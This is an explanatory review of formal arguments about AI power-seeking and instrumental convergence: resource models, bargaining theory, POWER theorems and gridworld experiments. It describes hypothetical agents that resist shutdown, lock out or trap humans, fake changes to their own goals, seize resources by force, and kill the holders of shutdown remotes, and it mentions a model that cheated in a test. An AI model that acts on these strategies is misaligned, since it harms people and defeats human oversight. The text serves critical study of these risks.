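In their worked example, the agent takes nearly everything. Each region of the "Bit Universe" is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which releases one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X, or spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, and it may value those in some regions more than others.

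Suppose there are two regions of four bits each, and the agent starts with no energy. Its home region is 0000, and each 1 there adds 1 to its utility. The other region is 1010, and its inhabitants want it to stay that way. If the agent uses only its home region, it can burn two bits to turn the other two into 1s, for a utility of 2. The table shows its best plan when it can use both regions.

| What the agent values in the other region | Home region at the end | Other region at the end | Total utility |
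|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1111 | XXXX | 4 |
| Each 1, at 2 | 1XXX | 1111 | 9 |
| The pattern 1010, at 5 | 11XX | 1010 | 7 |

The inhabitants lose their pattern in the first two cases, even though the agent in the second values their region more than its own. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reached the same conclusion for the Bit Universe in general. Whatever the agent's weights, it either burns a region's bits or rearranges them to suit itself. The third case can't arise in the Bit Universe, because the agent can value only 1s, but the general model allows it. In that case, the agent would gain 2 at home by burning the other region but lose 5 by spoiling the pattern, so it leaves the pattern alone.

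In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that the weights come from outside the model. He argues that designers could simply give the region where people live a large weight, and the agent would then move resources into it. The second row shows that a large weight isn't enough if it is attached to the wrong thing, but the third shows that the right goal does protect the region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that designers could easily write such a goal, because human preferences are complicated. They may be right, but Thorstad points out that their theorems don't support this claim.

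In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad makes a related point about people. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. In the model's terms, his Δ is larger than the value of the money.

The physicist Frank Tipler offered a different reason for optimism, that resources are so plentiful that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an indifferent agent can use both the asteroids and the Earth. It will spare the Earth only if stripping it takes more resources than it yields, and every square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, compares the Earth's share of the Sun's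 light to $77 of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Being able to easily afford $77 does not by itself give Arnault a reason to give it away.

### When force pays better than trade

J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser argued that trade and cooperation are themselves convergent instrumental goals, and that capable agents will therefore tend to behave ethically. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent trades only as long as it gains more from trade than from force.

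Suppose trading with a neighbour is worth 1 per period to an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. The agent could instead try to seize resources worth 30. The attempt reduces the agent's payoff by 8 whether or not it succeeds, and it ends the trade.

| Chance of success | Value of seizing | Value of trading | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 × 30 − 8 = 7 | 10 | Trade |
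| 60% | 0.6 × 30 − 8 = 10 | 10 | Either |
| 90% | 0.9 × 30 − 8 = 19 | 10 | Seize |

The agent's goal is the same in every row, and so is its attitude to the neighbour. Only its chance of success differs.

Patience can favour either trading or attacking. With a discount factor of 0.95, the trade is worth 20, so the agent would trade even if an attack had a 90% chance of success. But that assumes the 30 is a single haul, such as a store of metal. If the agent would be seizing a mine that yields 3 per period, the mine is worth 30 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 60 at 0.95. The more patient agent would then attack even with a 50% chance of success, because the attack would be worth 0.5 × 60 − 8 = 22, more than the 20 from trading.

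*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that humans and human-level AI systems with conflicting goals are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. The paper proposes letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. It argues that many small trades would then create so much wealth over time that neither side would want to end them by attacking. This works only if the trade is worth more than what the winner of a conflict could produce alone with the loser's resources. A long future doesn't guarantee this, because the winner would have those resources for a long time too.

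### Comparative advantage

The economic principle of comparative advantage gives a reason to expect trade even between very unequal parties. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hotdogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total work without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
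| Total work with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia makes both hotdogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but its lead is bigger in buns. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, both countries save time. Sylvania is slower at making both goods, but it has a comparative advantage in hotdogs because it gives up fewer buns to make each one than Freedonia does.

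This calculation compares trade only with no trade. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* adds a third option, taking the other side's resources. In its example, a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person swaps a video for two hamburgers, the AI saves 10 joules. If the AI takes the person's 10,000 joules instead, it gains a thousand times as much energy, enough to make 500 videos. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) limits the argument from comparative advantage to cases where neither side can force the other to work or take its resources.

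Even without theft, the weaker side may not earn enough to live on. *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* explains that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but the market wage for that task can be very low. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but it wasn't always profitable to feed them. Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful, and think people will have something valuable to sell for longer than many others expect. They may be right, but people's work would also have to be worth more to the AI than the land and energy those people use.

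### Reputation

An agent that robs one neighbour may lose the trust of others. Suppose the agent with a 90% chance of success has a second trading partner, also worth 10. If that partner is certain to stop trading after an attack, the agent does better to keep the peace, which is worth 20, than to attack, which is worth 19. If the chance of losing the partner is below 90%, attacking is better. With two other partners who would react together, that threshold falls to 45%. Concern for reputation therefore protects a weak neighbour best when the agent has many other partners who would see the attack and stop trading.

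Reputation protects the victim less if the agent needs nobody else. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet again doesn't help them, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. Salib and Goldstein find the same weakness in a pact between humans and AI systems not to destroy each other, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue. They rely on ordinary contracts because a court can enforce those, though presumably only while the stronger party still has to obey the court.

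Building a reputation can also be a reason to fight. Fearon notes that a small state may fight a war it expects to lose so that others will think it hard to subdue.

### The costs of fighting

Fearon's main argument is that war wastes resources, so there should always be a deal that both sides prefer. Suppose two sides are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side, and both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. In general, if the whole prize is worth 1, side A wins with probability *p*, and the costs of war are c_A and c_B, both sides prefer peace when A's share is between

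p − c_A and p + c_B

The argument assumes that both sides are neutral or averse to risk, and that they can divide whatever they are fighting over.

In the trade-or-force example, the neighbour facing a 90% chance of defeat could hand over 10 of its 30 in advance. Attacking to take the remaining 20 would then be worth 0.9 × 20 − 8 = 10, the same as trading, and a slightly larger payment would make the agent prefer peace. But if the payment also raised the agent's chance of winning to 95%, attacking would be worth 11, and the agent would attack.

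This is an example of what Fearon calls a commitment problem. A side that expects to become stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later, so the other side may attack before that happens. A large advantage from striking first can also rule out a peaceful split. If whoever attacks first wins 80% of the time, each side expects 0.8 × 100 − 20 = $60 from attacking, and no split of $100 gives both of them that much. Fearon thinks such extreme cases are rare, and that the advantage of striking first more often makes other causes of war worse.

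A deal can also fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. If both are certain of victory, each expects $80 from war. They could compare their strengths, but each has a reason to exaggerate, and revealing a battle plan could ruin it. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects both kinds of failure to be especially likely between humans and AI systems of roughly human-level power, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and may grow in sudden jumps. He suggests measuring them better and capping their growth.

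### Becoming an agent that others want to help

Bostrom noted that an agent that depends on others may do better by changing its own goal, for example by adopting promise-keeping as a final goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops this idea. In its opening story, programmers are considering switching off a paperclip maximiser. The maximiser could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once they no longer threatened it. It therefore rewrites its utility function to give their wishes the same weight as paperclips.

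Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the machine will make 1,000 paperclips if it keeps running with its present goal, but has only a 10% chance of surviving with that goal, so it can expect to make 100. If it changes its goal, it will make only 500, but there is a 90% chance that the programmers will let it run, so it can expect to make 450. Changing its goal is therefore worthwhile even when judged by the old one.

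Miller and colleagues give three conditions for an agent to change its own goal. The agent must expect the change to serve its old goal, it must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to see at least part of its utility function. The last condition is hard to meet, because the agent would do better still by pretending to change, or by hiding a program that later restores its old goal. Others will look for evidence that is hard to fake. The ability to change also weakens ordinary reputation, because an agent that cheats can later rewrite itself to regain trust.

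An agent's changes to its own preferences needn't make it kinder. If two agents have to agree on how to split $100, one could give itself a strong aversion to accepting less than $80, and the other would probably accept the remaining $20. If both did this, they couldn't agree and neither would get anything.

Complete honesty can also hurt an agent. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the agent can't lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so the attacker will infer from silence that the castle is weak and destroy it. If the agent can lie, the attacker learns nothing and raids only the fields in either case. Suppose the agent loses 10 if the castle is destroyed and 3 if the fields are raided. It then loses an average of 5 if it can't lie and 3 if it can, so it would rather keep the ability to lie.

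### When one side is far stronger

All these restraints weaken as the gap in strength grows. If the stronger side in Fearon's example wins 99% of the time and war costs it only $1, it will accept no less than $98. Peace is still possible, but the weaker side can keep at most $2. For this reason, Goldstein excludes AI systems dramatically stronger than people from his analysis. He compares them to a person stepping on an anthill.

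An agent that is by far the most powerful in its environment also loses the incentive to please others. Miller and colleagues say such an agent needn't worry about how others treat it and would probably keep its original goal. In the paperclip example, a machine with a 95% chance of surviving any attempt to switch it off can expect to make at least 950 paperclips if it keeps its goal, but fewer than 500 if it changes it.

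Reputation could still matter if the agent expected to meet equally powerful agents later. Miller and colleagues suggest that a machine that had taken over the solar system might treat life on Earth well as a signal to powerful agents elsewhere in the universe. But this would help people only if those agents preferred partners that were kind to the weak and the machine cared enough about such a distant meeting.

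Concern for the people in the region could still stop the agent from taking their resources. If the Earth's sunlight is worth less than a billionth of the agent's income, even a slight concern for people could outweigh it. Yudkowsky agrees that a superintelligence that wanted to keep people alive could do so with a tiny share of its resources, but he doesn't think developers can make it want that.

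### What the model leaves out

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model can include other agents only as a predictable part of a region. The inhabitants can fight back in a way the agent foresees, so that the agent has to use more resources to take theirs. Unlike Fearon's states, they can't work out what the agent is planning and prepare for it.

People in one region also can't respond to what the agent does in another, because each region's next state depends only on its own state and the agent's action there. This assumption rules out alliances and reputation, so the model can't be used to show that they would fail. The agent can't change its goal either, which rules out the strategy that Miller and colleagues describe.

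Every action in the model has a guaranteed result, so the agent never risks losing a war. The theorems also don't cover attacks that permanently use up resources, however much they bring in, because a cheap lunch has to return everything the agent puts in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume the agent can find the best plan, and that a real machine might never discover a profitable way to strip a region.

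Finally, the agent is not part of the universe it acts on. For its makers to be able to switch it off, the model would need a region whose state could take away the agent's actions, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider a makeshift solution. The theorems identify conditions under which an agent takes resources, but they don't measure how many possible goals meet those conditions. Doing so would require a more general measure of power.

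## What the power-seeking theorems prove about other agents

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proposed a general measure of power and proved that, under certain conditions, staying switched on and keeping options open is optimal for most goals. The theorems describe a single agent, and philosophers disagree about what they imply for other agents.

### States, rewards and POWER

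Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. At each step, the world is in one of a finite number of states, and the agent takes an action that determines the probability of each possible next state. The agent receives a reward, R(s), whenever it is in state *s*. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state. The optimal value of a state, V*(s), is the expected discounted sum of rewards if the agent starts in *s* and follows the best policy.

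A state can be valuable for one goal and useless for another. To measure how useful a state is in general, Turner and colleagues average over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount factor. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't affect. The fraction in front turns a sum of rewards into a reward per step, so POWER doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

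Suppose a robot in a corridor can either switch itself off permanently or enter room A, where it can stay or move to room B and back as often as it likes. Each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Being off has a reward too, since an agent could want to be off. A robot that is off collects the same reward forever, which averages 1/2, so being off has a POWER of 1/2. A robot in room A can spend its time in whichever room has the higher reward. The higher of two such numbers averages 2/3, so room A has a POWER of 2/3. Entering room A therefore seeks POWER compared with switching off.

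This measure assumes the agent can always find the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy leads you to choose the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery. They also define a version of POWER that uses only the policies an agent knows how to find.

### Counting goals

POWER depends on which goals are averaged. If every goal rewarded only being off, being off would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore define "most" by counting the permutations of a reward function, which are the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. "Most" goals favour one option over another if, for every reward function, at least as many permutations favour the first option as favour the second.

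The table lists the permutations for rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The corridor's reward doesn't affect the choice, because the robot can't return there.

| Reward for being off | Reward in room A | Reward in room B | Best choice for a far-sighted robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Enter |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Enter |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Enter |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Enter |

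Four of the six goals favour entering if the robot's discount factor is above 0.5. Below 0.5, the goals split three to three, because in the fourth row the robot has to spend a step in room A before it reaches the better room, and that delay is no longer worthwhile.

The proof pairs each goal that favours switching off with one that favours entering. The second goal is the first with the rewards for being off and being in room A swapped. Entering is best for this second goal because the robot can stay in room A for ever, just as it can stay off for ever. No two goals share a partner, so at least as many goals favour entering as favour switching off. Turner and colleagues prove this for any discount factor, provided that the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after the other, and that the agent can't reach the same states by some third action.

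Few environments are that symmetrical. A second theorem needs less symmetry but covers only agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. For any given state, most goals lead such an agent to end up elsewhere, as long as there are other states where it could stay for ever. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, so these agents tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, running into a ghost leads to one ending, while escaping leaves thousands of others within reach. Most goals therefore favour escaping, though few of them resemble the game's scoring.

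Seeking POWER isn't always the best choice for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route has a POWER of 3/4 and another has 2/3, but the second is best for two-thirds of goals. The first route leads to more endings but is a detour for most goals.

### Proof and conjecture

Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources, "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They didn't prove this. The theorems contain no measure of what happens to another agent's POWER, and the paper acknowledges that nobody yet formally understood whether, when or why seeking POWER disempowers others. (Researchers have since measured two agents' POWER in small simulated worlds.)

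The theorems can still apply when a person would limit the agent's options. Suppose someone will switch the robot off unless it locks them out of the building. If the robot does nothing, it will be switched off, while locking the person out leads to the two rooms. The count is therefore the same as before, and four of the six goals favour locking the person out.

In other cases, the agent can gain POWER without taking any from others. Suppose the robot is shut in room A and can raise its POWER from 1/2 to 2/3 by opening the door to room B. If a second robot can use the door too, its POWER may also rise, but it may fall if the first robot then guards room B. The theorems show that the first robot has a reason to open the door, but they don't show what happens to the second robot's POWER.

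### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues prove only that power would be useful to agents. The argument for catastrophe requires a much stronger claim, that agents would pursue power so far that people permanently lose control. An agent in a good position to achieve its goals might use that position for something harmless, such as saving the whales or drinking green tea. Avoiding shutdown matters mainly if the agent is already doing something harmful, and doesn't show that it would start.

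He is right that the theorems leave out most of the argument for catastrophe. But the objection is weaker against a smaller claim about harm to others, because a robot that locks someone out to avoid shutdown has already acted against that person, whatever it does next.

His second objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The robot can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. Suppose Dreamland has eight states and the building has two rooms. A far-sighted robot's favourite of the ten states is then in Dreamland for 80% of permutations, so most goals would lead it to go there. Either this prediction is right and designers have an easy way to make AI systems harmless, or it is wrong because a sensible agent would see all the dream states as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict what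 agents will do.

One reply is that people build AI systems to do something useful. A delivery robot can't deliver parcels from Dreamland, however many options it has there, so it has the same reason to avoid Dreamland as to avoid being switched off. This reply seems right, but it is Omohundro's original argument about particular goals, and counting permutations adds nothing to it.

Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the goal it has, not on permutations of that goal. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping those values would make him rob her, but he could not easily have had the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more permutations that favour crime, without making him more likely to commit a crime.

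In an earlier paper, Thorstad similarly argued that if a theorem assumes nothing about how people design an AI system, it shows at most that they should use some judgement. Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They accept that designers try to choose good reward functions, but say it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

The earlier paper also objects that such theorems describe agents intelligent enough to overpower humanity but not wise enough to understand why they shouldn't. But that understanding may not be enough to stop an agent, since the model in the protein-design test cheated just after writing that it shouldn't.

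Tarsney instead replies that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. That is true, but the probability would need a justification, and Tarsney doesn't claim that real systems will have anything like random goals.

### Imperfect and trained agents

Turner and colleagues assume that agents follow optimal policies, which real systems rarely do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* removes this assumption. It considers any decision-making method with an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. A method is retargetable if, whenever a setting makes it pick from one set of outcomes, rearranging that setting can make it pick from another. If *n* rearrangements do this, and no two of them ever lead to the same setting, then settings that favour the second set outnumber those that favour the first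 by at least *n* to 1.

In a simplified Pac-Man with three endings (death, a cherry and an apple), survival is favored over death by 2 to 1 because the agent survives in two of them. This result applies to agents that learn by trial and error, and even to an agent that picks an ending at random, but not to one that does the same thing whatever its setting.

The count depends on what the setting controls. In another video game, Montezuma's Revenge, the player begins with five possible actions. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the setting gives a value to each action, most settings lead to death, because four of the five actions do. If it gives a value to each outcome, most settings lead to survival, because surviving makes many more outcomes possible.

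The paper suggests that better learning methods will be more retargetable over outcomes. DQN, an older method, explored too poorly to leave the game's first room, so changing the rewards couldn't send it elsewhere. Go-Explore explores better and can probably learn to reach many different outcomes. The paper speculates that sufficiently advanced training will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world.

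None of this shows which goal an agent will learn. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only the goals that fit an agent's training, which are those its behaviour in training served as well as possible. They give the example of CoinRun, a game in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Getting the coin and reaching the end were both goals that fit that training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

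Suppose a trained agent arrives somewhere entirely new and can either shut down or carry on. Rearranging the rewards of states it has never visited doesn't change how well a goal fits its training, so all the rearranged goals remain possible. Krakovna and Kramar prove that if the agent can reach *n* states that it can keep returning to, at least n/(n + 1) of these goals favour carrying on. The robot in the corridor can reach two such rooms, so at least two-thirds of its possible goals favour carrying on. With nine rooms, at least 90% would.

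The agent must also be far-sighted enough. In this model the agent gets the shutdown reward only once, so a room counts towards *n* only if the agent's discounted visits to it add up to more than one. Room B, which the robot reaches on its second step, counts only if γ / (1 − γ) > 1, so the discount factor γ must be above 0.5.

The most doubtful assumptions are that the agent learns a random one of the goals that fit its training, and that it can't get from the new situation to any state it visited in training. CoinRun shows that training can produce an unintended goal, but that goal wasn't random, since the agent ran to where the coin had always been. Thorstad's objection therefore still applies, because training may make some of the fitting goals much more likely than others.

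*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to worry that doesn't depend on counting goals. A system with a harmful goal might behave well whenever it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Training would then reward the good behaviour and reinforce the harmful goal behind it. This argument is speculative, and it assumes that the system already has a harmful goal and understands that people are supervising it. If it is right, training could make power-seeking more likely than a random choice of goals would.

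Turner and colleagues also assume that the reward function describes what the trained agent wants. In a footnote to a later version of their paper, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, they say this is roughly true in some cases, such as a chess program rewarded only for winning, and false in others. But if such a program's states are only chess positions, the theorems apply only to its options within the game.

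### Power as a choice of lotteries

Tarsney defines power for agents that care about final outcomes rather than step-by-step rewards. An agent's power is the set of lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with the probability of each. To represent ignorance about the agent's goal, he assumes that every permutation of a utility function is equally likely, that no utility function is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

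If one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. Survival usually meets this condition, since an agent that stays alive can often do nothing and get the same result as if it had died. If a position expands the agent's choices in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is virtually certain to choose it and would run at least a small risk to get it.

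Most real choices create some possibilities and close off others, so neither condition applies. Tarsney therefore also compares positions after relabelling their outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do, but then an agent with more options may be no better off. Suppose one path gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while the other offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If outcomes 1 and 2 swap labels, the second path offers everything the first does, plus another lottery. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 will take the first path, and an agent with the opposite preference will take the second, so each path is equally likely.

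Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. The table applies his proof to four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The picky agent gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0, while the easygoing agent gives one 0 and the rest 1.

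| What the agent can do | Expected utility, easygoing agent | Expected utility, picky agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 0.33 |
| Favour one outcome | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Bring about any outcome it likes | 1 | 1 |

The easygoing agent prefers the first position and the picky agent prefers the second. Tarsney's assumptions allow almost all random agents to resemble one or the other, so any ranking of these two positions could be wrong.

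The last row is what Tarsney calls absolute power. No position is better for any agent, so the problem of ranking disappears. Absolute power can also justify large risks. Suppose both agents are in the second position and can gamble for absolute power, but get their worst outcome if they fail. The picky agent should gamble if its chance of success is above 50%, and the easygoing agent if its chance is above 83%.

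Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive as absolute power, so Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is a better guide to agents that have a good chance of getting such power. These agents might still not seek power if they expected to do very well without it or if seeking it meant giving up too much. When many agents are about equally strong and none can hope to dominate, the theory may predict very little. An agent could also dislike seeking power in itself, which Tarsney leaves for later work.

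### When one agent's power comes at another's expense

An agent can have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. He imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that they would go along with any other suggestion. Each friend could get any pizza just by asking, so they all have absolute power over the order at the same time.

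If two of the friends wanted different toppings and refused to give way, at most one could be sure of getting the pizza they wanted. Tarsney thinks power is at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. Two chess players who both want to win a match are in this position. But their conflict comes from their goals and the rules of chess, and doesn't show that either would gain by controlling the other's life outside the match. Tarsney leaves open when disempowering others is a convergent instrumental goal. In 2026, Thorstad found that Turner and colleagues' conjecture about resources still lacked a detailed argument.

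In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers what an agent with random desires would do. In a single choice between two actions with different expected consequences, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. For example, if it can rob its neighbour or leave the neighbour alone, it is as likely to prefer one as the other. The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model was indifferent to its neighbour, whereas an agent with random desires might care about the neighbour or about the robbery itself.

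The agent becomes more likely to choose some actions than others once it has a series of choices to make. Suppose it is offered one prize a day for five days, and each day it can either take the prize, which ends the game, or wait. The first prize will be its favorite only one time in five, so it has an 80% chance of waiting on the first day. Gallow finds that such agents tend to choose actions that allow more choices later, leave less to chance and preserve their current desires.

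Keeping choices open can mean risking death. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it but gives it the same choice again if it survives. Only one plan begins with the safe option and many begin with roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably play roulette.

Gallow doubts that these tendencies would lead an agent to eliminate people. People might threaten an agent's future choices, but living among them also gives it more decisions to make. Whether removing a rival increases an agent's options therefore depends on what the rival would otherwise do. Trying to eliminate people could also leave a lot to chance, since success would depend on how they responded. And even if the tendencies made elimination somewhat more likely than other actions, it could still be very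 unlikely, just as people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034 but rarely say either.

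## Small simulated worlds with several agents

*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) describes experiments that measure what happens to one agent's POWER when another agent gains some, which Turner and colleagues' theorems don't show. An agent's POWER is how well it could do on average across many random goals. Harris and simonsdsuo put two agents on a small grid and calculated each one's POWER for every combination of positions. One agent stands for a human and the other for a powerful AI, but both are simple programs that can only move one cell at a time or stay still.

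### The human learns first

In each experiment, the researchers first give the human a random goal. The human learns the best policy for that goal while the AI moves at random. The researchers then freeze the human's policy, give the AI its own goal, and let the AI learn the best policy against it. They repeat this for many pairs of goals and average the results.

This order represents a future in which AI systems learn so much faster than people that people seem not to change. It also spares the researchers a choice that would affect the agents' POWER, since two agents that kept adapting to each other might settle into any of several stable pairs of policies.

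The set-up is limited because the human can't adapt to the AI. It learned its policy while the AI wandered aimlessly, and it keeps that policy after the AI has learned to exploit it. This may be part of why the human loses, and it means the set-up can't represent two evenly matched chess players.

### Unrelated goals on a nine-cell grid

The smallest world is a 3×3 grid with two agents. The agents can share a cell, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. The centre offers the most options because every other cell is at most two steps away.

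When both agents had the same goal, they had the same POWER in every state. The human had slightly more POWER in a corner with the AI in the centre (0.921) than with their positions reversed (0.914), because the AI used its freedom of movement to pursue their shared goal.

When the agents' goals were unrelated, the human did best in the centre with the AI in a corner, and did worse the more options the AI had. Across the 81 states, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.5, so states that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. The researchers call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

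The AI's POWER depended on its own position and hardly at all on the human's, even though the name suggests that each agent gains from the other's weakness. This was probably because the AI could predict the frozen human almost perfectly and work around it. The human did badly when the AI was well placed, but on this grid the AI had almost nothing to gain by forcing the human into a worse position.

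### How similar the goals had to be

The researchers then made the two agents' goals more alike by giving the agents identical goals with probability β and unrelated goals otherwise, so that the goals had a correlation of β. The correlation between the agents' POWER rose to zero when β was about 0.2, and to 1 when the goals always matched.

With this method, each agent's POWER in a given state is a weighted average:

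POWER = β × (POWER with identical goals) + (1 − β) × (POWER with unrelated goals)

An example with invented numbers shows where a threshold comes from. Suppose that with identical goals, both agents have 0.04 more POWER in one state than in another. With unrelated goals, the AI still has 0.04 more in the first state, but the human has 0.01 less. After mixing, the difference for the human is

0.04β − 0.01(1 − β) = 0.05β − 0.01

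This is zero at β = 0.2. Above that value, both agents do better in the first state. The threshold would be one-third if the human had 0.02 less with unrelated goals, so it depends on the world as well as on the goals.

The threshold also depends on how the goals are mixed. A correlation of 0.2 here means that the AI has exactly the human's goal one time in five and an unrelated goal the other four times. The researchers could have produced the same correlation by making each of the AI's rewards a blend of the human's reward and a random number. The AI would then always have a goal slightly like the human's, and the threshold might be quite different. A designer therefore can't use the 0.2 figure to determine how closely an AI's goal must match a person's.

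Correlation can also mislead as a measure of safety. An AI's goal might match the human's in nearly every state, except that the AI's favourite state is the human's worst. The correlation would be high, but a capable AI would aim for that state.

### Trapping the human in a corridor

Harris and simonsdsuo next used a maze with 31 open cells, again giving the agents unrelated goals. They varied how far-sighted the agents were and whether both could occupy the same cell. The table shows the correlation between the agents' POWER.

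| Discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Stopping short-sighted agents from sharing a cell reduced the conflict between them. Each now lost options when the other stood next to it, so both did better farther apart. In one pair of neighbouring positions, the human's POWER fell from 0.680 to 0.640 once the AI could block its way.

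The same rule increased the conflict between far-sighted agents. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner, and an agent standing at the exit can trap the other inside. The AI's POWER was highest when the human was in that corridor and the AI was close enough to trap it. The human's POWER was much lower in these positions. The AI's advantage appeared abruptly as the discount factor rose above about 0.9.

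The AI therefore gained from the human's bad position only when it was far-sighted and the two couldn't pass through each other. Far-sightedness alone didn't make the conflict worse. When the agents could share a cell, the far-sighted AI was largely indifferent to where the human was, and the correlation was closer to zero than for short-sighted agents.

### Interference built into the rewards

Part of the conflict arises because these experiments define each agent's goal as a reward that depends on both agents' positions. The human might receive 0.9 for standing in a corner while the AI is in the centre, but only 0.1 for the same corner after the AI moves one step. Every move by one agent changes the value of every cell for the other, so neither can ignore what the other does, even if their preferences are unrelated.

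Suppose instead that each agent's reward depended only on its own cell. On the nine-cell grid, where the agents can pass through each other, neither could affect the other. Each one's POWER would depend only on its own position, and the correlation across the 81 states would be zero. So the correlation of −0.5 doesn't show that unrelated goals are enough to cause conflict. The agents also need some way to affect each other's results, which the rewards actually used guarantee.

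The corridor result depends less on this choice of reward, because a trapped human can't reach the cells it wants under either kind. But the AI would probably gain less from trapping the human if its rewards depended only on its own cell, because the only benefit would be having the human out of its way. Researchers could test this with POWERplay, the software for these experiments, which Harris announced as an open-source release.

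Thorstad's first objection to the power-seeking theorems also applies here, because POWER doesn't measure behaviour. The AI's high POWER near the corridor means that being able to trap the human is useful on average across random goals. That average doesn't show how often the AI used the trap, and an AI whose favourite state had the human in the middle of the maze would let the human out.

Harris and simonsdsuo describe their evidence as anecdotal examples chosen from hundreds of experiments. In early tests, the results also depended fairly strongly on how the AI behaved while the human was learning. If the AI followed a fixed routine during that period instead of moving at random, it could exploit the human more easily later.

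### A protector with a reason to kill

An agent might harm others even if its goal is to keep them safe. *Toy model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a grid with four robots and two weaker agents. The weaker agents want exactly one box pushed into a marked square. One carries a remote control that can switch robots off, and the other carries a remote that can change robots' goals. A robot gets a remote by running over and killing the agent that holds it.

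| Robot's goal | When it would kill |
|---|---|
| Push in as many boxes as possible | If it could get away with it, since the weaker agents want only one box |
| Keep boxes out | If the weaker agents could move boxes or build robots that would |
| Push in exactly one box | If the weaker agents might switch it off first, or cause more boxes to be added later |
| Keep as many of the weaker agents safe as possible | If killing one would save the other |

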